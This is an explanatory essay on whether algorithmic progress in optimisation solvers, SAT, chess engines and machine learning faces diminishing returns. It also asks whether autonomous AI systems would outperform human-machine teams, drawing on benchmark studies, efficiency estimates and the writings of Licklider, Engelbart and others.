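# Diminishing returns in algorithmic progress, and whether AI systems working alone would outperform human-machine teams

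## The two questions and how they are connected

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods computers use to solve problems, rather than in the computers themselves. It occurs in long-established fields such as mathematical optimisation, the search for the best choice among very many (the cheapest set of delivery routes, for example), and in machine learning, where a program learns rules from examples. Researchers disagree about whether this progress is getting harder to achieve. They also disagree about whether, once artificial intelligence (AI) is very capable, AI systems working alone will do intellectual work better than people and AI systems working together.

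People often argue the two questions together. Some reason that if better algorithms become ever harder to find, no AI system will get far ahead of the others, and people using good AI will remain competitive with AI systems working alone. Those who expect AI systems to take over and speed up the search for better algorithms usually expect the opposite. Both positions conflate several claims, partly because "slowing down" and "doing better" can each mean more than one thing.

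### What counts as an algorithmic gain

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into a result. Suppose the task is to find a name in an alphabetical list of one million names. A simple procedure reads from the top and may need 1,000,000 comparisons. A better one compares the name with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain it, and repeats. Twenty comparisons are always enough, because halving a million twenty times leaves less than one name.

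Doubling a computer's speed is a hardware gain. The computer finishes the top-to-bottom reading in half the time but still makes up to a million comparisons. The halving procedure is an algorithmic gain because it reaches the same result with less computation. *Algorithmic efficiency* means how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed result, and it doubles when the computation needed halves. In this case it has risen 50,000-fold. The same figure can also express a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which computation would have to grow for the old algorithm to match the better one. Here, reading from the top would need 50,000 times the computing power to finish as quickly as the halving procedure.

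The gain depends on the size of the job. With a thousand names, halving takes at most 10 comparisons, while checking the names one by one takes up to 1,000, so the gain is only 100-fold. An algorithmic change like this, whose compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of computation, is called a *scale-dependent improvement*.

Data is also an important source of progress in machine learning. A program that learns to spot tumours from 100,000 labelled scans will usually make fewer mistakes than one that learns from 10,000, even if the learning procedure and the chips are identical. An algorithmic gain in machine learning is a change to the learning procedure or the program's design that lets the program reach the same error rate with less computation. This gain is harder to separate from other sources of progress than it was in the names example, because developers tend to introduce new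 designs, more chips and new data at the same time.

### Three meanings of "slowing"

A claim that algorithmic progress is slowing may mean that the growth rate has fallen, for example from efficiency doubling every year to doubling every two years. It may instead mean that there are *diminishing returns*, where each further proportional gain takes more research effort than the last. Or it may mean that there is a *ceiling*, a proved or physical limit beyond which no algorithm for the problem can improve.

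Returns can diminish while the growth rate stays constant, as long as effort grows. In the invented figures below, each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more work than the one before. The field's workforce also grows by 50% a year for the first three years, and then hiring stops.

| Doubling of efficiency | Cost in researcher-years | Researchers at work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
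| Second | 150 | 150 | 1 year |
| Third | 225 | 225 | 1 year |
| Fourth | 338 | 225 | 1.5 years |
| Fifth | 506 | 225 | 2.25 years |

Gains became harder to achieve at the same rate throughout, and only the hiring changed in the fourth year. Someone who recorded only the dates of the doublings, however, would conclude that the field was healthy for three years and then slumped. Progress can also slow without diminishing returns, as it would if half the researchers left a field in which gains were no harder to achieve than before. A chart of efficiency over time therefore cannot show whether returns are diminishing unless one also knows how much effort went in.

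Diminishing returns also don't imply a ceiling. Each doubling could require more resources than the one before, as in the table, without there ever being a last doubling. Searching the list of names does have a ceiling, because one comparison can at best halve the remaining possibilities. No procedure that works by comparing names can guarantee success on a million of them in fewer than twenty steps. The halving procedure already reaches that limit, so more research on it would be wasted.

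A separate limit applies to how well a task can be done, however much computation is used. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of objections to the view that AI threatens human survival, uses "headroom" to mean the room left to improve on human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, since a competent person already plays it perfectly. Weather forecasting may have little, since chaotic systems become unpredictable beyond some horizon. Where a task has no headroom, more efficient algorithms cannot make an AI system better at it than a competent person. The essay's guess, labelled as such, is that the tasks that matter most have plenty of headroom.

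### The partnership of person and machine

The idea that a person and a computer might think better together is almost as old as the electronic computer. The American psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, based it partly on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs, though he was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. He thought a machine could do most of these tasks better, so he proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

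Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought it quite possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he conceded the distant future to "machines alone". But he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computters together would make the main intellectual advances. He based its length on the estimate of a study group working on Air Force problems that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years to build the partnership, which left 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might turn out to be 10 or 500.

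Two years later, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a research programme for raising a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems. Its main example is an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk draws the excavation, shows the structure from any side, and works out when a window will reflect the sun onto the road. Engelbart listed four means of augmentation (artifacts such as computers, language, methodology and training) and argued that changing one would change the others. He wanted researchers to pursue the quickest gains first and use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones, so he recommended starting with a system to help computer programmers.

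In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) traces a long-running dispute to these two texts: whether AI should be a teammate or a tool. This reading has some merit, but the contrast is weaker in the original texts. Tong describes Licklider's partnership as co-equal, whereas Licklider gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant.

Licklider and Engelbart both used the unaided person as the standard of comparison. Licklider predicted that the human-machine partnership would far outperform "man alone", and Engelbart aimed to make a person more capable than before. This comparison was natural in 1960, when almost no machine could do a whole intellectual job, but it is less informative when a machine can.

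Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accordingly distinguish two standards. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI system alone. Write *T*, *H* and *A* for the performance of the team, the person and the AI system on the same task:

- augmentation: *T* > *H*
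- synergy: *T* > the larger of *H* and *A*

Every case of synergy, where the team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, is also a case of augmentation, where the team outperforms the person alone. But augmentation can occur without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system alone 73 per cent, and people who saw the system's predictions 69 per cent. The team was 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the system alone.

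Augmentation is still the right test in some settings, such as when law or safety rules out full automation and the only choice is between a person with AI and a person without it. But it cannot show that people should stay involved when automation is an option. That would require measuring the AI system alone, which most experiments do not do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes (standardised comparisons of performance) in *AutoAnalysis*, and only 171 came with that measurement.

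### Two contests

An *autonomous system* does a task from start to finish without human contributions during the work. In a *human-machine team*, one or more people and an AI system contribute to the same result. How the two compare depends greatly on which AI the team has.

If a human-machine team uses the same AI as the system working alone, any improvement in the algorithms is available to both, and they differ only in what the person adds or takes away. A person with perfect judgement about when to step in would never make the answer worse, because she could always pass the machine's answer on unchanged. Real people lack that judgement, and the participants in the hotel-review experiment did worse than the system they were using, so they must have overruled its correct predictions more often than its wrong ones.

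If the team's AI is older or weaker than the one working alone, the person also has to make up the difference between the two machines. The pace of algorithmic progress affects how large that difference is. Being a year behind is a small handicap in a field where AI barely improves in a year, but it may be impossible to overcome where AI improves tenfold.

Arguments about human-machine teams often do not specify what is being compared, or they make an uneven comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage quoted on AI Snake Oil, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially people in teams with "simple automated tools". Those tools are much weaker than the AI the teams would compete against. If the prediction failed, we still would not know how well the same forecasters would do with the best AI available to them.

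In an essay, AI Impacts argues for comparing AI systems with people who have state-of-the-art AI and other tools. Its example is an autonomous AI artist, which would work far faster than a human artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators. The autonomous system might still keep some advantages. The same capability may not exist as a tool. A system given the final goal may make better choices along the way than separate tools that each do one part. Using a built-in ability is also smoother than operating a tool, as mental arithmetic is smoother than using a calculator. AI Impacts expects this last advantage to matter little in large, important tasks, where operating the tool takes a trivial share of the time. It argues only that the gap might be small, not that people would win.

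The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, propose a contest that fits neither description exactly. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The human-led firm's AI can be up to date, but it is "short-term" AI, which produces work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, and cannot plan its own strategy over years. Barak and Edelman doubt that this ability would help much, because the world is too chaotic for very elaborate plans to work. Their point about the limits of planning is reasonable, but human executives may still be far below those limits, in which case a better planner would have plenty to gain.

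### The combined argument

The reasoning that leads from harder algorithms to durable human-machine teams can be put as follows.

1. Each further gain in algorithmic efficiency costs more research effort than the last. *(Needs evidence: measurements of gains together with the effort behind them.)*
2. Research effort will not grow fast enough to offset this, even when AI systems do much of the research. *(Needs evidence: how far AI can replace researchers, and what else research depends on.)*
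3. So autonomous systems cannot pull far ahead of the AI that people already have. *(An inference, which also needs evidence about hardware, data and who has access to the best systems.)*
4. A person working with that AI adds enough to close whatever gap remains. *(Needs evidence: experiments that measure the person, the AI system and the team.)*
5. So people with good machines keep up. *(Follows if the rest holds.)*

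The argument that people will keep up because gains get harder also depends on claims about research effort and about what the person adds, and much of the disagreement is over those claims. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Someone who believes his argument can accept that gains get harder and still expect research effort to keep pace.

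Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their "diminishing returns" are returns to greater intelligence in setting long-term strategy. Evidence that these returns diminish is not evidence that better algorithms are getting harder to find, or vice versa. They also suggest in passing that if AI improves mainly through more computation, there are hard limits on how far an AI system could improve itself through better software alone. This supports the argument against runaway self-improvement but weakens the inference to slow progress overall, because a developer with enough money could pull ahead by buying chips even if algorithms stopped improving.

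The answers to the two questions can also be completely independent. Barak and Edelman mention that a ten-dollar calculator outperforms every person at arithmetic. It will stay ahead even if nobody discovers a better way of multiplying, and a person who checks its sums by hand only adds delay. In other work, the algorithms might improve quickly for decades and the team might still outperform the machine alone, because the person supplies something the machine can't get, such as knowledge of what a client will accept.

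## Gains and ceilings in optimisation and classical algorithms

How long researchers can keep improving an algorithm depends partly on whether the problem has a ceiling and how close the best known method is to it. Mathematicians can determine both exactly for a few problems, but not for most commercially important ones. For those, the evidence has to come from records of past speed-ups, and the size of a recorded speed-up depends heavily on the measurement method.

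### Proved ceilings

There is an easily proved limit on how efficiently a list can be sorted by comparing pairs of items. Three names can be arranged in six orders. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and sorting three names will sometimes take a third. In general, *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders. A list of *n* items has *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so any method that always works must sometimes make at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million.

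Sorting a million items by comparing every item with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, sorts short stretches of the list and then merges them in pairs. It needs at most about 18.95 million comparisons, roughly 26,000 times fewer, and no method that sorts by comparing items could lower that maximum by more than about 2.5 per cent.

The proof of this ceiling assumes that the method compares items, so the ceiling doesn't apply to methods that sort in other ways. Counting sort, for example, can sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100 by tallying how many pupils got each mark and then writing the marks out in order, without comparing any two. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, count about 4*n* steps for this method, or four million for a million marks.

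Smooth convex optimisation has a similar history. The task is to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function whose slope changes gradually. Gradient descent, the basic method, repeatedly measures the slope and takes a step downhill. In the table, *L* is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, *R* is the distance from the starting point to the lowest point, and the error is the remaining height above the lowest point.

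| Method or limit | Error after *k* steps | Steps until the error is a millionth of *LR*² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | at most *LR*² / 2*k* | 500,000 |
| Nesterov's accelerated method (1983) | at most 2*LR*² / (*k* + 1)² | about 1,400 |
| Lower bound for methods that use only slopes | at least 3*LR*² / 32(*k* + 1)² | about 300 |

The mathematician Yurii Nesterov improved the bound on the error after *k* steps from order 1/*k* to order 1/*k*² by adding momentum, so that each step also depends on the direction of the previous one. The lower bound comes from a function designed to be hard, with very many variables, in which each measurement of the slope reveals only one new variable. A method that has taken few steps relative to the number of variables has no information about most of them, so its error cannot fall faster than order 1/*k*².

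That left a gap between about 1,400 steps and 300. In 2016 Donghwan Kim and Jeffrey Fessler published a method that needs about 1,000, and a year later Yoel Drori proved that no method using only slopes can guarantee fewer when there are enough variables. Guaranteed performance therefore improved about 350-fold in 1983 and 1.4-fold in 2016, and it cannot improve further. As with sorting, methods can beat the limit by using more information about the function, such as how its slope changes.

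### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, apply to methods that search for the best of a finite set of options and learn about an option only by trying it. Provided they never try the same option twice, all such methods, from random guessing to the most sophisticated search, do equally well on average across all possible ways of assigning values to the options.

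An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box may or may not hold a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever the searcher finds in one box, each unopened box holds a prize in exactly half of the remaining arrangements. Opening a box therefore gives no clue about where to look next, and no order of opening is better than any other.

But this average gives equal weight to every arrangement, and almost all arrangements lack the patterns that practical problems usually have. For example, swapping two stops on a delivery route tends to change its length only a little, so a good route is evidence that similar routes are good too. The theorems also measure effort only by the number of options tried, whereas a program that uses the constraints of a scheduling problem can discard millions of schedules without trying any of them. The theorems therefore rule out a search method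 that is best at everything, which few people need, but they don't limit how much methods for scheduling or routing can improve.

### The record of commercial solvers

Linear programming finds the cheapest plan when costs and resource use are proportional to the quantities chosen, as when a refinery blends oils. Integer programming adds the requirement that some quantities be whole numbers, because an airline cannot assign 3.5 aircraft to a route. The usual method ignores this requirement at first and solves the linear problem. If the answer contains 3.5 aircraft, the program splits the problem into one version with at most three and another with at least four, then does the same with each. The tree of versions can grow to millions of branches, so much of the research has gone into keeping it small. One way is to add "cutting planes", which are constraints that exclude fractional answers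 but no whole-number ones.

Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the companies behind the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, has kept some of the longest records of solver performance. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2017) ran successive versions of CPLEX on the same type of machine to solve one linear production-planning problem with about 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a 43,500-fold speedup from software alone.

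Progress on linear programming then almost stopped, and Bixby reported little since 2004. This may not be a ceiling, because people in the field also thought in the mid-1980s that linear programming software had gone about as far as it could. Shortly afterwards, new "interior-point" methods, which move through the middle of the set of possible plans instead of along its edges, set off the gains of the 1990s.

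For integer programming, Bixby put the speedup from software alone at 29,530-fold between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX. Gurobi's releases from 2009 onwards added a further 43-fold speedup, bringing the total since 1991 to about 1.3 million-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. The last of those releases was 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor, the largest step of the six. Part of the earlier speedup was a one-time gain from old ideas. Bixby attributed a jump in 1998 to a "theoretical backlog" of techniques, including cutting planes, that researchers had worked out over decades and commercial developers had mostly left unused.

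These numbers could be biased in either direction. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the person who designed the benchmark and did the analysis ran a company selling a solver, and so had an incentive to show large gains. It also notes that a cap on running time understates the gains, because it makes the old solvers, which reach the cap most often, look faster than they are.

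The cap on running time may explain why two estimates of CPLEX's speed-up between its 1991 and 2007 versions differ by a factor of more than 400. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi ran both versions on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up of 67.9. Bixby's estimate is the larger one. In Lodi's test, the 1991 version solved only about 15 per cent of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds. Counting each unsolved problem as solved at the limit would make the measured speed-up far too small. Bixby multiplied together the gains from one version to the next, which avoids some of this problem but compounds any error.

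### Software against hardware

Koch and colleagues tried to separate the gains from algorithms and hardware. They ran solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer and took the fastest result from each generation on every problem. To measure the hardware gain, they ran old code on a Pentium III from around 2000 and on the modern machine. Hardware was about 20 times faster. Algorithms were about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for integer programming, so the combined speedups were about 180-fold for linear programming and 1,000-fold for integer programming. Algorithms for integer programming improved by about 22 per cent a year.

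That 50-fold average covers only the 105 integer problems, out of 339, that both generations could solve within a day. The larger change was that the new solvers could solve problems the old ones could not. Of 240 problems in a standard benchmark set, 149 remained unsolved by every old solver after 24 hours on the modern machine, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Including such failures can produce almost any speed-up, depending on the time limit and the penalty for each failure. Koch and colleagues got a 37-fold speed-up with a one-hour limit, and an 8,125-fold speed-up with a 24-hour limit and a heavy penalty.

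This partly explains why published totals vary so much. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the gain in integer programming since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including hardware improvements. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* gives a historical speed-up of a trillion times.

Koch and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of CPLEX which suggest that its algorithmic gains slowed. One found an average speed-up of about 12 times between the 1997 and 2002 versions, or roughly 64 per cent a year. The other found 4.71 times between 2002 and 2012, or roughly 17 per cent a year. The studies used different problems, and the earlier period includes the 1998 release, so the comparison is stronger evidence that a burst ended than that gains declined steadily.

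Koch and colleagues observe that each new algorithmic idea in their field helps a smaller share of problems than the ideas before it, which is the closest thing to direct evidence of diminishing returns. They also report that every release still brings significant improvement. In their account, an algorithmic advance typically makes a problem solvable, then software and hardware both reduce the solution time, and once the problem is easy, almost all further gains come from hardware. A benchmark made of old problems will therefore show algorithmic progress slowing even if the field is doing well on new ones.

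The accumulated gains also don't seem to keep the leading companies ahead for long. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that some of the solvers launched since 2019, a group that includes products from Cardinal Operations, Alibaba and Huawei, already rank among the top performers in Mittelmann's benchmarks.

A neater way to compare software with hardware is to run old and new programs on both old and new computers. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on the same 200 problems, using both a 1999 computer and a 2019 one, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The table shows the average number solved.

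| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer beat old software on the new one by 94 problems to 80. The two combinations tie at 124 if a problem counts as solved when any solver in the group could solve it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, but warn that the result may not hold for other problems or solvers.

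Better hardware alone added 27 problems and better software alone added 41, but the two together added 138 (bottom right of the table). Much of the progress required both, because new solvers use techniques that need a fast machine with plenty of memory. The solver that won the 2019 competition did worse on the old computer than the best 2003 solver did on the new one. Any estimate of the percentage of progress due to software therefore depends on how the joint gain is divided, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it.

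The gap between software and hardware gains is much wider in integer programming. Bixby estimated that 2017 software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 machine.

### Beyond solvers

Solvers are a poor guide to algorithms in general because they attract attention for having improved so much. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked at SAT, game playing, factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning, and found that algorithmic gains on tasks in these areas had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains. Many of her sources had picked their examples because of rapid progress, so she advised treating such estimates as optimistic.

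Her SAT data are less open to that objection because they come from regular competitions with published rules. The time needed to solve practical and hand-made problems fell by 19 per cent a year between 2007 and 2011. It fell by 24 per cent a year for problems that had first taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9 per cent for those that had taken less than a second. This pattern fits the life cycle Koch and colleagues described for integer programming.

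Grace also warned that whether progress seems to slow depends on the measure used. As a chess program's speed repeatedly doubles, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, its playing strength rises linearly, and the number of moves it looks ahead grows more slowly still. In machine learning she found "steeply diminishing" gains in percentage accuracy, but an improvement from 90 to 91 per cent may be worth far more to a user than one from 30 to 31.

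Another way around the selection problem is to let textbook authors choose the algorithms. Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 "families", each made up of all the algorithms for one problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, for instance from *n*² to *n* log *n*. By that standard, families averaged 1.44 improvements after the original algorithm.

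Individual algorithm families differed greatly from the average. Just under half showed little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because researchers replaced a method whose computation grew exponentially with problem size with one whose computation did not. Whether the median family improved faster than hardware depends on the size of the problem.

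| Items in the problem | Median improvement a year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

These improvements grow with the size of the input, like the halving procedure for finding a name in a list. One of the fastest-improving families of algorithms solves the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the known method took about *n*³ steps, and by 1982 there was one that took about *n*. For a million numbers that is a trillion-fold gain, compared with about 30,000-fold from 30 years of better hardware, a researcher told the Computing Community Consortium (2024). In the four decades since, no method has improved on how the number of steps grows with the length of the list, and none can, because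 any method must read all *n* numbers.

Sherry and Thompson found a slowdown: in the 1970s researchers improved 34 per cent of the families already known, and the share fell in later decades. They suggest that the easy discoveries may have run out, that some families had reached their mathematical limits, and that researchers may have turned to approximate methods, which the survey excludes. Of the half of families with "little or no improvement", some had nothing to gain from the start and others may never have received much attention, so this group should not be read as families that once improved and then stopped.

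The survey also leaves out most of what made commercial solvers faster. A technique that makes typical scheduling problems 50 times easier but doesn't help with the worst possible one counts as no improvement. The survey therefore probably understates the progress users notice, though it is a better guide to how often someone finds a fundamentally better method.

It is still unclear why algorithms have so often improved at roughly the same rate as hardware. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* favours the explanation that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore until computers get faster. If so, some of the progress that these studies attribute to algorithms is indirectly due to hardware.

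### Chess engines

Chess seems ideal for measuring software progress because programs have competed for decades and Elo ratings put them all on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to take about three-quarters of the points in a match. Grace found that programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades and that hardware was responsible for perhaps half of the gain, though she called the estimates very noisy.

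*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a proposal for an experiment, explains why a single percentage cannot show how much progress came from software. Progress comes from better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers. Experimenters would play an old engine against a new one in two settings. On the old engine's hardware, they would reduce the new engine's computing power until the two were level. On the new engine's hardware, they would instead increase the old engine's power. In the proposal's illustrative numbers, the new engine might need only 1 per cent of the old hardware to draw level, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. The same software progress would then equal a 100-fold gain in computing power by one test and a 10,000-fold gain by the other.

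A commenter on the proposal who had run related tests guessed that about 70 per cent of the gains over 25 years came from software. He estimated that the engine Stockfish had gained roughly 700 points in about eight years on constant hardware, while faster hardware had added about 375 over the same period. Another commenter objected that matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate the gain.

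The commenter's other figures show that the compute-equivalent gain has no single value, because it depends on the test hardware. Doubling a very small amount of computing power adds about 300 points, but after about ten doublings the next one adds only about 30. If the new software were always 700 points stronger, the old engine would need five times the computing power to catch up at 300 points per doubling, and about ten million times as much at 30 points per doubling. These are not measurements, since the real lead would surely vary with the hardware too.

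Since 2020 Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions, and developers use a great deal of computation to train such networks beforehand. In a test that counts only the computation used during play, all the benefit of that training will appear as software progress.

### Improvements found by machines

AI systems have recently begun to find better algorithms for some heavily studied problems. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev discovered shorter sequences of machine instructions for sorting. Its routines were up to 70 per cent faster on very short lists but only about 1.7 per cent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items, which is unsurprising because existing sorting algorithms were already close to the theoretical limit.

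AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on a wider range of problems. People supply a starting program and an automatic test that scores each new version. Language models propose changes to the program, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that takes up much of the computation in machine learning. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2-by-2 matrices that, when applied twice, reduces the 64 to 49. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48, using complex numbers. Within weeks Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic had derived a 48-multiplication version that doesn't need complex numbers.

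Saving one multiplication in 49 is a reduction of 2 per cent. The saving compounds on larger matrices, because one can divide a matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, divide each block the same way, and save one multiplication in 49 at every level. A matrix with 1,024 rows has five levels, so the saving in multiplications reaches about 10 per cent. Additions and moving data through memory also take time, so the practical gain may be smaller or disappear.

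The record also needs qualifying because Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers with only 46 multiplications. The method relies on *a* × *b* equalling *b* × *a*, which is not generally true when *a* and *b* are blocks of numbers, so it cannot be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices in the same way.

Other machine-assisted gains from the same period are of similar size. In 2025 researchers combined machine learning with combinatorial optimisation to find RXTX, a method that multiplies a matrix by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) with about 5 per cent fewer operations. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one routine used in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered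 had recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Such savings are worth a great deal of money at Google's scale, but as algorithmic gains they are small beside the 22 per cent a year that Koch and colleagues measured for integer programming. However, AlphaEvolve found them in code that skilled engineers had already worked hard to optimise.

Nobody knows how much faster matrix multiplication can get. Any method must read all *n*² entries of each matrix, and Strassen's takes about *n*^2.81 multiplications. Theorists have reduced the exponent to about 2.37, but these methods have such large constant factors that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the 1990 algorithm that began this line of work, or of its successors.

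## How fast machine-learning algorithms improve, and whether the gains depend on scale

A solver either finishes a scheduling problem or runs out of time, so researchers can time an old version against a new one. Training a language model, which learns to predict the next word in a text, has no such endpoint, because the model keeps getting slightly better the more computation its developers use. To measure a compute-equivalent gain, researchers therefore pick a level of performance and compare how much computation each training method needs to reach it.

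An early estimate came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained well-known systems and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to published results on the same task and estimated that the computation needed halved every 9 months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the confidence interval for that halving time as 4 to 25 months, which includes the earlier estimate.

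### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate for language models also relies on past results. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered data on about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The data cover each model's date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), amount of training text, and *loss* on a standard collection of text. Loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. The estimate takes four steps.

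1. Start with a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* words of training text, loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants.
2. Assume that better algorithms make each parameter and each word worth more every year, at a constant rate of growth. A 2020 model then behaves like a larger 2015 model that has read more text.
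3. Find the constants and growth rates that best fit the data.
4. Combine the two growth rates. Training computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so doubling the worth of either one doubles the "effective" computation. If parameters doubled in worth every 24 months and words every 12 (invented figures), effective computation would double three times in 24 months, or once every 8.

Ho and colleagues found a doubling every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold increase each year, which later authors usually round to threefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding total for 2012 to 2023 as 22,000-fold.

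One weakness is the assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. If the developers with the best algorithms also tend to run the largest training runs, the effect of one can easily be attributed to the other in a statistical fit. A 2026 review from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, discusses this problem. Its writer, who also worked on the original estimate, concedes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The review also gives a wider confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, based on updated data.

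A second problem is that the computation used to train notable models rose over time, by about 4.1-fold a year. Suppose a method invented in 2017 is twice as efficient as its predecessor in small training runs and 100 times as efficient in huge ones. As training runs grow, each new model will have a larger advantage over the old method, and the fit will show steady yearly progress even if nobody has invented anything since 2017. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the benefit of scale could differ between designs or change over time. These predicted the held-out results almost as well as the formula they chose, so we can't tell from the historical data which is right.

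Some researchers avoid the formula. They choose a level of capability, find models that reached it with successively less computation, and fit a trend line to them. This method needs fewer assumptions but often leaves only a few models to compare. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

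### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations directly in an ablation experiment on a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They used a model with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
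|---|---|
| Newer formula for how each unit responds to its input (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of recording word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| Rescaling values before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| Choice of schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

Multiplying such gains together gives too large a total. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four older components at once. The modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient if the separate gains multiplied, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, was 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains multiplied.

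They attribute this to modern components suiting one another. A Ford Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved. But the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7.

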